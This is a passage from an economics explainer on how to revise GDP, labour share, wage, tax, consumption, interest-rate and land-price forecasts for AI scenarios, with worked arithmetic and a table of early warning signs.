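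This explanation is less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had two decades to adopt the technology. Economists also mention ageing, political conflict and shortages of energy and chips. The uncertainty around their median is wide. Karger and colleagues' combination of the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario gives a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s exceeds 8.4% a year, and a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults are working or looking for work. The AI experts' median growth forecast for the same period is 5.3%.

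Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited are in the sample, although weighting the economists by experience and region changed their results little. The experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. Their answers therefore predate most of the progress in AI during 2026. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they expect different economic effects from the same AI, so news about AI's abilities might not bring their forecasts closer together.

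Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. The public's median forecast for growth in the late 2020s was about 2.5% a year, much like the economists'. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put those answers into their model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3% and the median labour share was 57.2%. The samples differed, but the contrast suggests that many people expect capable AI without working through what it would do to GDP.

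### A revision worked by hand

Take a forecast for 2030 in which GDP without AI is 100 and wages are 60. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP is 132 and the labour share is 45%:

132 × 0.45 = 59.4

Total wage income is therefore about the same as without AI. A forecaster who raised GDP but kept the share at 60% would predict wages of 79.2, a third too high. The same error would also affect payroll tax forecasts. If a government expected $2,000 billion in payroll taxes without AI, scaling with GDP would raise the forecast to $2,640 billion, while scaling with wages would lower it slightly to $1,980 billion. In the United States the loss might be a little smaller, because Social Security tax applies only up to an earnings ceiling and the extreme scenario shifts pay away from office and professional jobs.

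The error is the old labour share divided by the new one. It is about 7% in the substantial scenario and 1% in the modest one.

In the extreme scenario, about 8% fewer people have jobs, so the same total pay gives each remaining worker about 10% more on average, while output per worker rises by about 45%. A forecaster who assumed that wages rise in step with productivity would again overestimate average pay by about a third.

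In all three scenarios, total wage income ends up within 1.5% of its level without AI. As a shortcut, a forecaster could therefore keep total wages on their no-AI path and assign AI's entire contribution to capital income. This shortcut depends on how easily the supply of capital can expand. In the extreme scenario, total wages would be about 17% lower than without AI if capital were slow to expand, and about 17% higher if it expanded freely.

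### Revising a forecast line by line

Many forecasts do not state what they assume about labour's share. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) has a table of published forecasts with a column for this assumption, and the entry for Goldman Sachs is "not discussed". The first step is therefore to divide a forecast's total wages by its GDP for each year. If the result never changes, the forecast has assumed a stable share. The next step is to revise the forecast's lines in order, because later lines use the results of earlier ones.

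A growth forecast should replace the fixed trend with ordinary growth plus a separate estimate of AI's contribution, for example from Acemoglu's formula with current inputs. A growth rate from a period of rapid adoption should not continue indefinitely. The 15.4% in the extreme scenario occurs while AI is spreading through cognitive work, and that source of growth runs out. Lasting double-digit growth would require machines that can do nearly all the work of producing more machines, or research that keeps accelerating.

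Forecasters should calculate the labour share from how much work machines take over, less any new tasks for people, instead of holding it constant. The Anthropic Institute model starts with a labour share of 60%, but the BLS series for nonfarm business stood at 52.7% in late 2026, so forecasters should apply the model's proportional change to the BLS figure rather than use the model's level. In the extreme scenario the share falls by a quarter, which would take the BLS figure to about 40%.

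A wage forecast should use the wage identity for average pay, then forecast groups of occupations separately. It should cap pay at the machine's cost for work that AI can do. Other workers may gain at first, but the forecast needs a date after which robots can do their jobs too. Before that date, their higher pay makes the average understate cognitive workers' losses.

**Consumption.** Adding up spending from each type of income gives a better forecast than assuming a fixed share of GDP. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56% larger. At the model's depreciation rate of 5% a year, replacing the extra equipment that wears out takes about 10 of the extra 32 units of GDP. If owners spend half of the rest, consumption rises by about 11 units, compared with 21 if it stayed at two thirds of GDP. AI hardware depreciates faster than the model assumes, which would widen the difference.

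A tax revenue forecast should project each tax from its own base. If taxes take 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, then without AI they raise 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. In the extreme scenario they raise 18 and 11, or 29. Scaling revenue with GDP would predict 32, which is about 10% too high, a much smaller error than for payroll taxes alone. Spending may need a larger revision. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP.

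**Interest rates.** A simulation can replace the fixed interest rate with a range that depends on growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. With Korinek and Suh's values, growth of 2% a year goes with a return on capital of 8% after depreciation, and growth of 18% goes with a return of 40%. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the return rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, but the model omits this effect on saving, and the Institute expects that including it could raise the return substantially.

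Government bonds pay less than the average return on capital, but their yields would probably move in the same direction at first. With federal debt at 120% of GDP, as CBO projects for 2036, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1.2% of GDP a year. The range should also include lower long-run rates, as in Caballero's model.

**Land and energy prices.** Forecasts should treat land, which is fixed, separately from electricity and computing hardware, which companies can produce more of. If land's share of income stays constant, land rents rise in proportion to GDP, so by 32% in the extreme scenario, and by more if land is hard to replace. Electricity may become expensive while companies build power plants, but its price should then fall back towards the cost of new supply. Computing hardware should likewise earn very high returns until enough of it exists.

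The most useful early sign is the share of work AI takes part in, because the three Anthropic Institute scenarios barely differ in GDP before 2028. In mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of work and took part in about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By the model's formula, that 1.4% would rise to about 2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. The other signs appear later and can have causes unrelated to AI.

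| Line | Sign that should trigger the revision | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI does well over 4% of work by early 2028, or output grows quickly for a year without more hours | Recovery from a recession |
| Labour share | It falls fastest in industries where AI replaces workers, while their output grows | Firms with more market power |
| Wages | Pay and hiring fall for experienced staff in jobs AI can do, while sales of the same services rise | Competition from abroad |
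| Consumption | Spending lags GDP for several years while profits and investment surge | An ageing population that saves more |
| Tax revenue | Payroll taxes lag GDP while taxes on profits outpace it | Changes in tax law |
| Interest rates | Long-term rates after inflation rise together with private investment | More government borrowing |
| Land and energy | Land rents and prices in long-term electricity contracts outpace other prices | Planning rules or fuel shortages |

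A forecaster can adjust a forecast before these signs appear by weighting the scenarios. The surveyed economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Using these as weights for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios raises expected GDP in 2030 by about 9% but total wage income by only 1%. The two sets of scenarios don't match exactly, since the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots and the Anthropic Institute's extreme one does not. The forecaster can update the weights as new data on AI use arrive.
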